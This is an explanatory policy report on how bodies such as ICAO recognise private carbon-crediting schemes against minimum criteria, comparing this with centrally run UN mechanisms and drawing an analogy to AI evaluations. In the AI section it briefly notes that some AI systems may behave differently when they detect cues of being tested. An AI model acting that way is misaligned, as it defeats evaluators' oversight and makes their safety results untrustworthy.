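# How an international body can recognise private standards by assessing them against minimum criteria

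## What it means to recognise a scheme rather than run it

When an international or public body recognises private standards, it accepts certificates from outside organisations rather than certifying anything itself. The body publishes minimum requirements, compares each organisation's rules with them, and lists the organisations that pass.

International aviation uses this arrangement for carbon credits, certificates that each represent one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of or removed from the atmosphere. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, runs the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines under CORSIA must buy and cancel credits to offset emissions above an agreed level. IATA's *Fact sheet CORSIA* lists 130 participating states as of January 2026.

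In March 2026 Gold Standard (2026), a crediting organisation in Geneva, announced that Shell had retired 180,000 Gold Standard credits on behalf of Japan Airlines. Of these, 130,000 came from a programme in Malawi that distributes wood-saving cookstoves to rural households. The history of any of the Malawi credits shows what each organisation does.

ICAO's Council, on which 36 states sit, approves the criteria for programmes that want to supply credits. It then decides which programmes meet them, on the recommendation of a Technical Advisory Body. ICAO assesses each programme as a whole and does not examine the stoves in Malawi, the company that distributes them, or the credit.

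Gold Standard is one of the programmes that passed. It sets the rules for projects, decides which calculation methods they may use, and issues the credits into a public registry. Private programmes write their own methods but also use methods from elsewhere. The Malawi stove project, developed by a company named Hestian Innovation, uses AMS-II.G. This method for efficient wood-burning appliances comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, the UN's own crediting programme.

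Before the project can earn credits, an auditing firm independent of the developer checks the plan against the rules (validation). Later, for each period in which the developer claims reductions, the firm checks the claimed figures (verification). The auditors read documents, visit the site, interview people, and request corrections that the developer must settle before they sign.

Malawi's government also had to agree, because the reductions took place there and it could otherwise have counted them towards its own climate target. It issued a letter authorising airlines to use them. Such letters have been hard to get. The airlines' trade association warned in African Pilot's *IATA and industry partners urge governments to expedite release* that airlines would run short of usable credits without the letters.

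Under its own guideline, Gold Standard labels a credit as eligible for CORSIA only if the developer has this letter and ICAO's exclusions do not cover the credit. Japan Airlines could then use the credit by having it cancelled. Shell retired it in the registry, so nobody can sell it or claim it again. According to Fastmarkets' *CORSIA Phase 1*, the spot price for such credits was $21.25 a tonne around the start of December 2025.

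### The terms, and three neighbouring arrangements

In this example, ICAO is the *recognising body*, the public or multi-stakeholder body that assesses outside schemes and lists those that meet its criteria. A *scheme* is an outside organisation's rules and procedures for certifying something, and the word also refers to the organisation that runs them. Gold Standard is a scheme. CORSIA is ICAO's system of obligations for airlines, so despite its name it is not a scheme in this sense. The auditing firm is the *verifier*, which checks a single project, company or AI system under a scheme's rules.

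*Minimum criteria* are the published requirements that every scheme must meet to be recognised. Schemes can differ in what else they require, and airlines can choose among them. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026) lists ten recognised programmes for the years 2024 to 2026. S&P Global reported that in September 2026 Japan Airlines and Singapore Airlines together retired 400,000 credits from a Cambodian stove project under the Verified Carbon Standard, a rival of Gold Standard. An eligible tonne from either scheme counts equally towards an airline's obligation.

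Recognition seldom covers everything a scheme issues. The *scope of recognition* is the set of activities, methods and dates that recognition covers, along with any exclusions. Gold Standard (2024) summarised its own scope for 2024 to 2026, which sets four conditions. The project must have started its first crediting period in 2016 or later, the emission reduction must occur between 2021 and 2026, and the host country must have authorised the use of the credits. Gold Standard must also have verified either that the country has adjusted its emissions accounts or that a guarantee covers the credits.

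Exclusions vary from scheme to scheme. The 2021 to 2023 terms in ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units* (2026) barred airlines from using credits from the Global Carbon Council's nuclear or carbon-storage projects. For the Climate Action Reserve, a scheme based in the United States, ICAO excluded nature projects that might release their carbon again and whose rules for monitoring and compensating for such losses ran for less than twenty years.

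The recognising body can also grant *conditional recognition*, which takes effect only when the scheme has made specified changes. If a recognised scheme later revises its rules in a way that would alter the answers on which its recognition rests, the revision is a *material change*, and the recognising body has reason to reassess the scheme.

Like ICAO, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) assesses carbon-crediting schemes, but it does so for those who buy credits by choice, using ten *Core Carbon Principles*. It applies its requirements to both crediting programmes and the credits they issue, so a programme can pass while some of its credits do not (ICVCM, 2024). In *The Standards-Regulation Nexus*, a study for the British Standards Institution, Lang and Messenger (2024) describe both ICAO's criteria and the Core Carbon Principles as "meta-standards", a layer of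 governance above the schemes. They thought such layers could become important but found their effect still unclear in 2024.

Several other arrangements resemble recognition closely enough to cause confusion.

| Arrangement | Example | Who writes the detailed rules and decides single cases | What the body at the top judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | ICAO and Gold Standard | The outside scheme, using verifiers' reports | Whether the scheme's rules and procedures meet minimum criteria |
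| Central operation | The Clean Development Mechanism | The central body | The individual cases, with verifiers' help |
| Accreditation of verifiers | A national accreditation body and an auditing firm | The scheme writes the rules; the verifier checks cases | Whether the verifier is competent and impartial, usually against an ISO standard |
| Mutual recognition between equals | Two countries that accept each other's product tests | Each country, for its own producers | Whether the partner's system is good enough to rely on, in return for the same treatment |

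One arrangement can form part of another. ICAO's list for 2021 to 2023 includes the Clean Development Mechanism, so a centrally run programme can itself apply for recognition. Accreditation can also be a condition of recognition. In June 2020, ICAO narrowed Gold Standard's scope, at Gold Standard's request, to exclude very small projects that no accredited verifier had checked. Mutual recognition differs from the other arrangements because it runs in both directions, whereas ICAO assesses Gold Standard without being assessed in return.

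### What a carbon credit measures

A *carbon credit* is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent reduced or removed. One tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of any greenhouse gas, such as methane, that has the same warming effect as one tonne of carbon dioxide. A reduction is emissions that did not happen, so to count it, somebody has to estimate what emissions would have been without the project. That estimate is the *baseline*. CORSIA has a different kind of baseline, which is the level of airline emissions from which ICAO's rules calculate what airlines must offset.

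Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 households cook on open fires and that burning their wood releases 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per household each year, or 4,000 tonnes in all. Some of that wood grows back and takes the carbon in again, so it adds nothing lasting to the atmosphere. If 60% of the wood does not grow back, the baseline is 2,400 tonnes. New stoves halve the amount of wood burned, which brings emissions down to 1,200 tonnes:

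2,400 − 1,200 = 1,200 tonnes reduced, or 1,200 credits.

If the true share of wood that does not grow back is 30%, the baseline should have been 1,200 tonnes. Emissions with the stoves are 600 tonnes, so the real reduction is 600 tonnes and half of the credits represent no reduction. Yet the developer distributed every stove, the households used them, and the verifier counted them correctly. The error comes entirely from the assumed share of wood that does not grow back, which specialists call the fraction of non-renewable biomass.

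*Additionality* is the requirement that the reduction would not have happened without the income from credits. If the government had been about to hand out the same stoves for free, the credits would pay for a change that would have happened anyway.

*Leakage* is a rise in emissions that a project causes elsewhere. For example, households with new stoves leave more wood in the forest, and their neighbours may burn it. A careful method estimates this rise and subtracts it from the project's emission reduction.

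*Permanence* matters most for forests and soils. A protected forest can burn ten years after the owner has sold the credits, releasing the stored carbon. This is called a reversal. Many schemes hold back a share of the credits in a buffer pool and cancel them when a reversal occurs. ICAO excluded some Climate Action Reserve credits in its 2021–2023 terms because their projects carried a reversal risk and the scheme had exempted them from contributing to its buffer pool.

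*Double counting* occurs when two parties claim the same tonne of emission reductions. If Malawi reports lower emissions because of the stoves while Japan Airlines uses the same reductions to offset its flights, each tonne is counted twice. Under the Paris Agreement, the host country prevents this by making a *corresponding adjustment*, which means adding the tonnes it has given up back onto its reported emissions. The government's letter of authorisation is valuable because it commits the government to making this adjustment.

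### AI evaluations and private AI safety standards

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed comparable arrangements for artificial intelligence. An *AI evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a system can break into computers, an evaluator might build practice networks with known weaknesses, give the system the tools a human intruder would use, let it try many times, and record how often it gets in. To test behaviour, the evaluator might give the system a task that it could finish more easily by ignoring an instruction. To test safeguards, the evaluator tries to get the system to give answers it should refuse to give. Results depend on the conditions of the test. A system that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones, a new version may behave differently from the old, and some systems may act differently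 when they have cues that they are being tested. A low score means that the evaluator did not find the ability, but the system may still have it.

A *private AI safety standard* is a set of requirements that a non-governmental organisation publishes for AI developers or the evaluators of their systems. It might specify which dangers to test for, how much access the evaluator must have, what result counts as a failure, and what the developer must do after a failure. It might instead deal mostly with management, such as who is responsible for a decision and how the company records incidents. A management standard is easier to audit, but a company can keep excellent records and still release a dangerous system. In recognition, the standard and its certification procedures together are called the scheme, and the evaluator is called the verifier. Some proposals use the term *independent verification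 organisation* for a private auditor that a public authority has designated as qualified to assess AI systems.

### Rules at one end, results at the other

ICAO judges Gold Standard's rules and procedures. Gold Standard relies on the verifier's report, and the verifier relies on the developer's records and on what it sees during a visit. The public cares about how much carbon stayed out of the air, but nobody in this chain can observe that directly, because it is the difference between a measurement and a baseline.

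A UN review of the same Malawi programme shows how wide the gap can be. Countries that authorise reductions for use by others must report on them under the Paris Agreement, and a team of experts checks the reports. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review under Article 6, paragraph 2* (2026) examines Malawi's account of how the stove programme protects environmental integrity. Malawi had replied, in essence, that the programme meets all of Gold Standard's requirements, follows AMS-II.G, uses international default values for the non-renewable share of the wood, and also applies a "conservativeness factor". The reviewers found that Malawi had not shown how following those rules avoids a net increase in global emissions, and they classed the omission as significant. Malawi supplied more information during the review but did not explain what the conservativeness factor was or what it applied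 to.

The reviewers checked a report and did not measure wood or emissions, so their finding is not evidence that the stoves saved less than Hestian claimed. It does show that citing a recognised scheme's rules is no substitute for arguing that the rules produce the result.

Double counting raised a similar difficulty. Gold Standard (2025) announced in November that Malawi had applied corresponding adjustments for the more than 1.5 million newly labelled credits. The UNFCCC reviewers found it unclear how and when Malawi would make the adjustments, because the government had not clearly defined the transfer that triggers them. Malawi answered that it had accounted for all the units in its national report. In fairness, Malawi had written its authorisation letter before the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted their list of what such a letter should contain. The review came out in June 2026,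 but Japan Airlines' credits had already left the registry by March.

This can happen without anyone in the chain cheating. ICAO can correctly apply its criteria to a scheme whose rules permit a generous method, the developer can follow that method exactly, and the verifier can truthfully confirm that the developer did so. Similarly, an authority can approve an AI auditor who runs the tests that a standard prescribes, and those tests can miss the danger. AI evaluators do have one advantage, because they can test the system again under harder conditions, whereas nobody can go back and check whether Malawian households would have kept their open fires.

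A recognising body can learn more about a scheme's results by examining its methods and sampling individual cases, as well as reading its rules. Each additional check takes staff and time, and brings the body closer to running the scheme itself.

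## Choosing between recognition and a centrally run scheme

Whether an international body recognises private schemes or runs its own, trustworthy certificates require someone to write the methods, vet the verifiers, decide whether each project passes, issue the certificates and keep a register of who owns them. A recognising body leaves all of this to outside schemes, but must be able to tell whether they do it well. The United Nations has run its own carbon-crediting scheme twice, so the costs and failures of central operation are on record.

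### The UN's own crediting schemes

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries and created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let those countries meet part of their targets with credits from projects in developing countries. The CDM's Executive Board approved the methods, accredited the auditing firms, registered the projects and issued the credits. The Protocol's member governments supervised the Board, and the host country had to approve each project.

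The CDM issued its first credits in 2005, eight years after the treaty, and then grew fast. Schneider, Jung and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learned from the Kyoto Mechanisms for the Article 6.4 Mechanism* that it had issued about 2.3 billion credits for 8,218 projects by October 2022, more than any other crediting programme, and had about 200 approved methods. Twenty-three projects that destroyed industrial waste gases earned over a third of the credits. Projects in China earned more than half, while projects in all of Africa earned 4%.

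Central control worked best on the auditors. In several cases the Board suspended a firm or withdrew its accreditation, and Schneider and colleagues credit these sanctions with improving the audits. The Board later added spot checks and regular monitoring. Schneider and colleagues also praise it for publishing project documents and detailed records of its meetings. But developers hired and paid their own auditors, a conflict of interest that the Board did not remove. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the CDM's successor could assign auditors by lottery and fix their fees.

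The rules themselves were weaker. Independent analysts concluded that a number of CDM methods probably overestimated reductions, and the tests of additionality had loopholes. One of them, the common practice test, was meant to identify projects that probably did not need income from credits because similar projects were already widespread. But auditors did not count projects that had registered with the CDM or applied to it, so each undeserving project that was approved made the next one easier to approve. In a province with 100 wind farms, 90 of them in the CDM, an auditor would count only ten, and wind power would look rare even if most of the other 90 would have been built anyway.

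The CDM's successor is the mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, also called the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism. A Supervisory Body elected by governments has taken over the Executive Board's role. One expert panel advises it on methods and another on accreditation. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 and the mechanism's basic rules in 2021. The Supervisory Body had adopted its first method, for landfill gas, by the end of October 2025, according to the UN climate convention's *Annual report of the Supervisory Body* (UNFCCC, 2025). The Supervisory Body approved its first credits in February 2026, for a project that distributes cookstoves in Myanmar.

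The first credits therefore came more than ten years after the treaty. Governments spent six of those years negotiating the basic rules, and they would have had to negotiate something under any arrangement, so not all of the delay can be blamed on central operation. The longer process also produced stricter accounting. With updated values and more cautious calculations, the Myanmar project received about 40% fewer credits than the CDM would have given it, according to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026). If the lower figure is right, the extra credits under the CDM would have represented no real emission reductions. However, this is the operator's account of its own rules, and a lower figure is not necessarily correct.

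### The Article 6.4 mechanism in 2026

The Supervisory Body relies on income from the projects it handles, and it has handled few so far. UNFCCC's *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body*, written for a meeting in July 2026, puts spending in the first half of the year at $8.4 million and income at $352,000. Nearly half of that income was a gift from Monaco. Existing funds cover the gap for 2026, but the draft projects a $4.7 million shortfall by the end of 2027, though new income may partly cover it.

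By then the Supervisory Body had accredited 17 verifiers and adopted a second method, for nitrous oxide from nitric-acid plants. It had finalised one of four requests to issue credits. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 expert panel recommends two new methodologies for PACM crediting* (2026) reported that two more draft methods were on their way to the Supervisory Body at the start of July. A lack of demand from developers is not the obstacle, since by February more than 165 projects had their host country's approval to move across from the CDM.

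The systems behind each credit take a lot of work to build. In late 2025 the credit registry was still an interim offline system, and its administrator made some transfers by hand. Accreditation also requires ongoing work. UNFCCC's *Status of Article 6.4 mechanism resource allocation plan 2024–2025 implementation* records 39 verifying entities under administration in 2025 and 11 assessments, fewer than planned. The Supervisory Body has no procedure yet for removing a project after registration. In May 2026 it agreed to ask governments in 2027 for a mandate to create one.

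Cookstoves have become the test of how strict the mechanism can be. The CDM had no rule for what happens if forest spared by the stoves later burns or is logged. In October 2026 the Supervisory Body required stove developers to put some credits into a buffer pool against that risk. It refused an exemption that developers, corporate buyers, some environmental organisations and the UN Environment Programme had requested.

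At the COP31 climate summit in Antalya a month later, a first draft decision called on the Supervisory Body to assess whether its cautious assumptions together cut credits too far. UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, relaying Climate Home News, reported that the least developed countries and a group including China, India and Saudi Arabia had raised this concern. The EU, Switzerland and Senegal opposed lowering standards. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reported that the summit's 46 decisions included some on Article 6, but didn't describe them.

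A single rulebook is attractive because it binds every stove project in the mechanism when the Supervisory Body tightens a rule. But everyone who dislikes the rule also knows which body to pressure.

### Leaving the choice to countries

By contrast, Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement lets governments trade emission reductions with each other and choose which scheme's rules to use. Malawi's stove credits, for example, used Gold Standard's rules. The selling country must make a corresponding adjustment, and UN experts review its reports, but no UN body approves the scheme or its methods.

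Even this arrangement needs some shared infrastructure. On 17 November 2026 the UN launched the first version of a registry for countries that have none of their own, with training and trial runs to follow from early 2027, according to Báo Mới's *Ra mắt hệ thống đăng ký quốc tế theo Điều 6.2* (2026). Delegates at the same summit were arguing about who should pay for registries and technical reviews. Several developing countries feared that new charges would keep them out, according to allAfrica's *Les négociations sur les mécanismes de coopération carbone en quête de consensus* (2026). Traders also lack standard documents that cover the special features of Article 6, so they draft new contracts for each deal, according to *Article 6 Of The Paris Agreement Decoded* (2026), a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

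Joint Implementation, which ran alongside the CDM under the Kyoto Protocol, shows the risk of leaving quality to governments. It issued 864 million credits, about nine in ten of them from Ukraine and Russia. On one of its tracks, the host government wrote the rules and supervised its own projects, and no international body could suspend an auditor for bad work. Schneider and colleagues report that for some project types, the emissions in project documents added up to more than the whole country had reported. Many credits came from projects that claimed to stop coal heaps catching fire, and those credits very probably represent no real reduction.

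Joint Implementation resembled recognition but did not qualify as it, because nobody checked the national rules against minimum criteria before credits were issued. Article 6.2 has better accounting to prevent double claims, but a country can still choose a generous method.

Under CORSIA, a country's credits can reach buyers only through a programme on ICAO's list, which has included the CDM alongside private programmes. The Supervisory Body now expects CORSIA to create demand for Article 6.4 credits too, so a centrally run scheme may need ICAO's recognition to find buyers.

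### Governing through other organisations

In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that good regulation takes independence, representation of the people whom the rules affect, expertise, and the capacity to run things day to day. No single kind of organisation, they argue, has all four. Companies know their industry but are not independent of it, while campaign groups are independent but have little capacity to run things. An international organisation can bring all four together by supporting and steering other organisations, which Abbott and Snidal call *orchestration*. They thought international organisations did far too little of it.

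Their later book with Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl, *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), defines orchestration more tightly. An organisation orchestrates when it enlists voluntary intermediaries and supports them to influence a third group. It cannot command the intermediaries. This distinguishes orchestration from delegation, in which an organisation hands over its own authority and can take it back.

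ICAO's relationship with Gold Standard has elements of both. Gold Standard existed before CORSIA, applied voluntarily and is not under ICAO's authority. But ICAO sets its requirements in advance and can remove a scheme from the list, which gives it more control than encouragement would. The 2015 book predicts orchestration where an organisation has little capacity of its own, capable intermediaries already exist, and member states disagree about what they want. It also helps if everyone in the field already looks to that organisation. Aviation fits this description fairly well.

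*Competence versus Control* (2020) describes a drawback of relying on intermediaries, which it calls the governor's dilemma. An intermediary is useful because it has knowledge and standing that the governing body lacks, but those qualities also make it hard to control. If the body tightens control, it may lose some of the competence it wanted. A recognising body faces this dilemma whenever it considers adding another requirement.

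Jessica Green's research suggests that private schemes do not always bring expertise of their own. In *Order out of Chaos* (2013), she mapped which carbon standards accept one another's rules and found the CDM at the centre, with private standards grouped around it. A scheme that borrows a CDM method does not have to write its own and gains some of the UN's credibility. Gold Standard, for example, has used the CDM method AMS-II.G in Malawi.

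ICAO found capable private carbon schemes partly because a centrally run scheme had spent years writing and revising methods that anybody could reuse. Anyone who copies this model in a field without such public methods may find much less capable private schemes. Schemes that borrow a method also take on its mistakes, so recognising ten schemes that use the same flawed method gives no more protection against that flaw than recognising one.

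### The case for recognition

Existing schemes already have methods, registries, staff and working relations with verifiers, while the Supervisory Body has had to build or rebuild all of these with money it does not earn. Recognising existing schemes reduces the number of experts a body needs, but it saves less than it seems to, because the body still needs some experts to tell a good method from one that is only plausible. *The interplay between voluntary and compliance carbon markets*, an OECD paper (Wetterberg, Ellis and Schneider, 2024), warns governments that making policy for carbon-credit markets can take significant technical expertise, administrative capacity and continuing expense.

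Recognition is also quicker. ICAO's member states agreed to create CORSIA in 2016, and by June 2020 ICAO had recognised Gold Standard. After six years of negotiation, the Article 6.4 mechanism took about as long again to get from its basic rules to its first credits. But recognising a scheme does not by itself produce usable certificates, and airlines still had to wait for letters from host governments.

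Another advantage of recognition is that several schemes can try different methods at once. If one scheme's stove method proves too generous, the recognising body can exclude that method and keep the others, whereas a mistake in a central rulebook affects every project that uses the rule. Proposals for "regulatory markets" in AI, in which governments would license competing private regulators, rest on a similar hope. However, trying different methods is only informative if somebody compares the results. Green's finding also suggests that carbon schemes have experimented less than their number implies.

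Governments that cannot agree on one set of rules may be able to agree on minimum criteria. A country that wants stricter stove accounting can require it for its own purchases while the others carry on. This is probably the best argument for recognition at international level, and the quarrel in Antalya illustrates it. But governments still have to decide how strict the criteria should be, and those that wanted lenient rules will want lenient criteria, so recognition reduces the disagreement without ending it.

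### The case against it

The main objection to recognition is uneven quality. Wetterberg and colleagues note that independent assessments have judged a large share of carbon credits low quality, with wide differences between market segments. A buyer who sees only "eligible" cannot tell a scheme that barely passed from one that passed easily. Schemes that compete for developers also have a reason to be lenient.

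Running a scheme centrally does not remove this problem. The quality of the CDM's methods varied even though it had one Board and one rulebook. UA.News cites a 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability* which concluded that cookstove projects may have received about ten times more credits than they deserved. CDM methods such as AMS-II.G are widely used in that sector. A body should therefore compare recognition with the central scheme it could realistically build on the budget it would get.

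Duplication is a more obvious drawback. Several schemes maintain rules for the same stove, so developers and buyers have to learn the differences. Recognising bodies add to the duplication, since ICAO and the ICVCM each assess many of the same programmes against separate criteria. Wetterberg and colleagues advise governments to coordinate and refer to common frameworks to avoid splitting the market. Some duplication is worthwhile, though, because a market with two sound schemes can survive the failure of one.

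Dependence on private bodies is harder to answer. A recogniser relies mostly on information from the schemes themselves. If one scheme issues most of the certificates, removing it from the list would hurt the users the list is meant to serve, which makes the threat of removal much less credible. A public operator also has dependencies. The CDM relied on auditors paid by developers, and the Supervisory Body needs more projects to cover its costs. A publicly owned certifier still has an interest in issuing certificates, but it has authority over individual cases, and there is usually a public record of how it used that authority.

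### Conditions that favour each course

If outsiders can measure results, a recogniser can let schemes differ and identify the bad ones by their results. If nobody can measure results, a central operator can't identify bad ones either, but it can at least impose one cautious assumption about them on everyone. Recognisers can do something similar by writing the assumption into their minimum criteria, but they then lose some of the variety they wanted.

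How serious a wrong certificate is depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. If a scheme finds it has issued too many carbon credits, it can cancel others to make up for them. But if one wrong certificate could do serious and permanent harm, the international body has good reason to make the final decision on each case itself.

A body can also write the most error-prone methods itself, or accredit the verifiers, and leave the rest to outside schemes. The experience of Joint Implementation suggests that methods and verifiers need international oversight most.

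| Condition | Favours recognition | Favours central operation | Carbon credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable schemes | Several operate already, and users could manage if one lost recognition | There are none, or only one, or all of them copy the same weak rules | Several, but many borrow CDM methods |
| Whether results can be measured | Outsiders can test results without relying on the scheme | Results rest on assumptions that nobody can check, so one cautious rule for all is safer | Partly: auditors can count stoves and measure fuel, but nobody can observe the baseline |
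| Cost of a wrong certificate | Errors are small, and somebody can make them good | One error can cause grave or permanent harm | Usually repairable by cancelling other credits, if anyone finds the error |
| The recognising body's leverage | The body controls a market or legal permission that schemes want, and can afford to withhold it | Schemes can ignore the body, but it has the mandate and steady funding to run its own | Strong for ICAO, which decides what airlines may use; weaker where buyers are free to use unrecognised credits |

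## Writing the minimum criteria

A body that recognises schemes run by others controls them mainly through its published criteria. ICAO's Council provisionally approved a set of criteria in November 2017, and ICAO's environmental committee then tested them informally on existing programmes. The Council adopted them in March 2019, according to ICAO's *Supplementary Information for Assessment of Emissions Unit Programs*, the form given to the first applicants. ICAO's *CORSIA Emissions Unit Eligibility Criteria* (2019) allows only the Council to amend them. Many of the criteria come with guidelines on how to interpret them.

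### ICAO's two layers

ICAO's *Supplementary Information for Assessment of Emissions Unit Programmes* (2026) contains the current criteria. Eleven, called the programme design elements, cover how a programme is organised, and eight cover the credits it issues. ICAO applies both sets to whole programmes because it expected that criteria for single methods and projects would take considerable expertise and money.

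| Design element | What the programme must show |
|---|---|
| Methods | Finished methods that developers can use now, and a public process for writing more |
| Scope | Public rules on which sectors, project types and places it admits |
| Issuing and retiring credits | Public procedures for issuing, cancelling and discounting credits, and for the length and renewal of crediting periods |
| Identification and tracking | A secure electronic registry with serial numbers, identified owners, screened account holders and periodic security audits |
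| Legal nature of the credit | A public account of what exactly the holder owns |
| Validation and verification | Standards for the audits and requirements for accrediting the auditors |
| Governance | Two years of continuous governance, a long-term plan that covers the programme's own closure, conflict-of-interest rules, and $5 million of liability insurance unless a public agency runs the programme |
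| Transparency and participation | Public comment periods and disclosure of all approved methods |
| Safeguards | Public safeguards against environmental and social risks |
| Sustainable development | Public criteria, and a rule that only projects reporting against them can supply airlines |
| Double counting | Information on how the programme deals with it |

The second layer, the credit integrity criteria, concerns whether a credit stands for a real tonne.

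| Integrity criterion | What the programme must show |
|---|---|
| Additional | A test that the law does not already require the reduction, plus at least one other test: barriers to the project, common practice, finances, or a performance benchmark |
| Realistic and credible baseline | Procedures that keep assumptions from overstating reductions and put the baseline below business-as-usual emissions |
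| Quantified, monitored, reported and verified | A check by an accredited, independent verifier after the reduction has happened and before the programme issues credits |
| Chain of custody | An identification number that anyone can follow from issue to cancellation |
| Permanent | Risk assessment, monitoring, and full compensation for reversals |
| Leakage | Procedures to monitor it and deduct it, including proof that replaced equipment is out of use or a deduction for its continuing emissions |
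| Counted once | The host country's written attestation, a comparison with that country's own reports, and a way to make good any tonne claimed twice |
| No net harm | Compliance with the law, and named institutions and procedures for enforcing safeguards |

Double counting appears in both tables. In 2020 the Technical Advisory Body (TAB), the experts who assess applicants for ICAO, decided to check under the design element only whether the programme explains its procedures publicly, and to judge the quality of those procedures under the integrity criterion. Assessors can check many of the other design elements in the same way, by reading the programme's rules, but words such as "realistic" and "conservative" in the integrity criteria call for judgment.

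The Integrity Council's ten Core Carbon Principles cover many of the same subjects as ICAO's criteria, but more briefly. Four concern the programme: effective governance, tracking, transparency, and robust independent validation and verification. Four concern emissions: additionality, permanence, robust quantification, and no double counting. The remaining two require sustainable development benefits with safeguards, and a contribution to the transition to net zero emissions. ICAO has no equivalent of the net-zero principle, which is meant to exclude projects that would lock in technologies incompatible with a net-zero economy. A separate Assessment Framework sets out the details. A programme proves its governance by submitting its rules, much as it does to ICAO, but on matters such as additionality the Integrity Council also examines the methods behind each type of credit.

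### Choices in the drafting

Most of ICAO's guidelines open with similar wording, that the programme should have procedures or provisions in place. Assessors can check these before a programme has supplied any credits, and without knowing how much carbon a stove in Malawi saves. But a programme can have a procedure for calculating those savings and still get them wrong.

ICAO required programmes to have procedures to compensate for any tonne of emissions reductions that both an airline and a host country had claimed. By January 2024, according to ICAO's *Clarifications of TAB's Criteria Interpretations Contained in TAB Reports* (2025), its Technical Advisory Body (TAB) had found only two programmes that fully met this guideline. For some others, TAB could think of cases in which the programme or the developer might refuse to replace the tonnes, or be unable to. An airline that had bought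 the credits in good faith would then have to pay again. TAB therefore asked for a clear commitment to compensate for the tonnes and reasonable assurance that whoever made the commitment could keep it.

That still means judging documents, though more closely. A criterion based on results would set, for example, a maximum share of credits that later prove unfounded. There is no agreed way to measure that share for carbon, which is the best justification for settling for criteria about procedures.

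The body must also decide how much detail to put in each criterion, and CORSIA's permanence criterion shows the benefit and the risk of leaving detail out. In its first assessment, reported in January 2020, TAB noted that the criterion required programmes to monitor, mitigate and compensate for reversals but set no period for doing so. TAB thought this reasonable because programmes differed too much for one period to suit them all. However, it found that a few programmes required monitoring for only five or ten years, and recommended that they extend the period to at least 2037, when CORSIA is due to end. A few of its experts thought even that too short, since carbon dioxide generally stays in the air for more than a century.

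ICAO's guideline now requires monitoring and compensation for at least twenty years from the start of a project's first crediting period, and forty years for projects that start after 2026. With fixed numbers, programmes know what to write and ICAO can treat them all alike. But the numbers came from experience with forests and farmland. By August 2025, TAB had already explained that a shorter period would generally be enough for engineered removals, such as carbon dioxide pumped into rock, provided monitoring continued until the remaining risk was negligible. A short principle would have covered the new technology without an exception, but it would also have let the five-year programmes argue that they complied.

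ICAO and the Integrity Council both give a yes-or-no decision rather than a score. An airline needs to know whether a credit counts towards its obligation, and a score of 70% wouldn't tell it that. Scores also let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. An excellent registry might offset an inflated baseline, even though it would only be keeping accurate track of credits that represent no emission reductions. The disadvantage of a yes-or-no decision is that a programme gains nothing from ICAO by exceeding the minimum.

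Minimum criteria can still allow some trade-offs. TAB assesses each programme's measures on permanence as a package, so a large buffer pool can help make up for a weakness in another measure. A yes-or-no answer also needs a rule for doubtful cases, because otherwise two assessors could agree on every fact about a programme and still reach opposite verdicts. TAB's procedures call for "a prudent, conservative, and risk-averse approach to evaluation", so that it recommends credits only when it is very confident that they meet the criteria.

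Some applicants are of kinds that the drafters did not have in mind. A government agency that runs a crediting programme does not need a plan for its own bankruptcy, and TAB decided in 2020 that the requirement to plan for dissolution did not apply to such agencies. It also accepted public-service laws on conflicts of interest in place of a programme's own rules. Programmes that credit a whole country or province for protecting its forests fitted the criteria even less well, because tests designed for a single project, such as whether it would have been profitable without credits, make little sense for a province. TAB assessed most of these programmes under a guideline for "non-traditional" tests.

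Letting schemes meet a criterion by equivalent means keeps good but unusual ones from failing on a technicality. But it leaves the assessor, rather than the written criteria, to decide what counts as equivalent, and it favours applicants who can present themselves as unusual. ICAO guards against this by putting the burden of proof on the programme.

### How "conservative" came to mean "below business as usual"

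In 2019 ICAO defined the baseline as the emissions that would have occurred without the project, on a conservative "business as usual" path. The guideline added that assumptions should not overestimate reductions, but neither the definition nor the guideline specified how conservative a baseline had to be.

In late 2021, governments meeting in Glasgow agreed rules for trading emission reductions under the Paris Agreement, which required countries to explain how their baselines were conservative and below business-as-usual projections. In September 2022, ICAO's Technical Advisory Body (TAB) compared this wording with ICAO's own requirement that baselines be conservative. It judged the two similarly strict, though it said the Glasgow wording could be read as stricter, or perhaps as laxer in some poor countries. It then decided to interpret ICAO's "conservative" as meaning below business as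 usual for credits used after CORSIA's pilot phase, which ran from 2021 to 2023.

In an invented example, a province is forecast to emit 1,000 tonnes, give or take 50, and emits 600 tonnes with the project. A baseline at the forecast gives 400 credits. A conservative estimate of business as usual might use the bottom of the range, 950 tonnes, which gives 350 credits. Requiring a baseline "below business as usual" rules out 1,000 tonnes but does not by itself rule out 999, which would give 399 credits. ICAO has not specified how far below the forecast a baseline must be, so the size of the gap still depends mainly on the older requirement to be conservative. The new wording does at least rule out the argument that the best available forecast is conservative enough.

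In January 2023 TAB noted that some programmes had added the new words to their procedures while others had not, and that it was too early to tell what difference the words would make in practice. It gave programmes until the reassessment for 2027 to 2029, at the latest, to follow its reading. It also asked programmes with non-traditional baselines to show equivalent outcomes, meaning that their calculations must guard against overestimation just as well. In March 2024 the Council adopted the whole reading as a formal guideline, as its environmental committee had recommended.

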